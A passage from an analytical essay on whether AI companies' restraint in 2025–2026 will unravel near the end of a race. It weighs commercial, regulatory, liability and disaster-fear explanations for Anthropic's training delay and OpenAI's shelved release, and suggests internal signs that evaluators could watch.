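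At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. This is weaker evidence against unraveling than Anthropic's delay, since a company that withholds a product can still use what it has learned to build the next one. It is better evidence that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure.

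If Anthropic and OpenAI slow down by similar amounts, neither loses much ground to the other. A comment by Roger Dearnaley on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggests that Anthropic could accept a delay partly because OpenAI was having problems and partly because Chinese companies were finding it harder to learn from American models. If so, the slowdown was a response to rivals becoming less threatening, and it could end when they recover.

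Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Dearnaley supports this position with hypothetical numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic moves quickly and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, although slowing down together would be better than either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic stays in front to set an example, it also induces the others to race.

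Lifland also expects the end very soon, but he concludes that restraint should come first. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

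### Which explanation fits

Commercial interest could explain much of Anthropic's conduct, both when it pushed ahead and when it held back. A pause hurts a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to every company would help it stay ahead. Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when a reputation for caution might have reassured investors, or a delayed product might have worried them.

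A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay announced so publicly. Neither had evidence, but an outside evaluator could settle the question by comparing the company's training plans from before and after the decision.

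Regulation is a second explanation. According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks have been a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California and European rules. Once a promise can have legal consequences, a company has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do, which might explain some of the softer language in Anthropic's new policy. But the prospect of new laws can also encourage caution. Shortly before a new Congress was due to take over, Amodei presented his company's measures as first steps toward the federal legislation he proposes.

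The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be cautious, and that threat grows when a known danger makes an accident foreseeable. Amodei wants any new law to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A court can't punish the winner of a decisive prize, so liability should restrain companies less if they believe they are about to win one. If fear of lawsuits affects their plans, they presumably expect courts to matter after the next model is finished.

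Fear of a disaster fits the events of autumn 2026 best, but its influence is hard to separate from that of shorter forecasts, because the forecasts got shorter at the same time as the danger became more vivid. In the earlier race with a very large prize and an advantage that lasts one round, a 1% chance that joint rushing destroys the prize supports restraint up to a monthly hazard of 2.4%. If a company comes to believe that the monthly hazard has risen from 1% to 7%, restraint fails. If it also raises its estimate of the chance that joint rushing destroys the prize from 1% to 10%, the limit rises to 20% and restraint survives.

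If the advantage from a breach lasts until the end of the race, the risk of disaster has to be above 29% for a company to hold back. Dearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 15% and 25%. A company with that view might hold back while its rivals can still recover from a breach, then defect once they can't.

The record from 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't show restraint weakening steadily as the end came closer. In February 2026, while forecasts were getting shorter, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it later slowed its training in the same month that forecasts shortened further. Three or four decisions by two companies are too few to measure a trend, and each has several plausible causes.

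They are also weak evidence about the last round. In laboratory experiments, practiced players cooperate for most of a game and defect near the end, so we would see restraint in the middle whether or not anyone defects later. One reader of StanislavKrym's post expected Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because defecting earlier would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for a minor gain. Rivals who share that expectation have a reason to rush shortly before that point, which could come in 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right.

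The first signs would probably be internal. A company might shorten the wait before it uses a new model for research, move staff from safety to capabilities, or limit what evaluators can see. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees', and they could notice such changes before the public does. Evaluators would learn most by recording the reasons managers give at the time, since managers could make the same decision because a rival has already done so or because they expect no next round.
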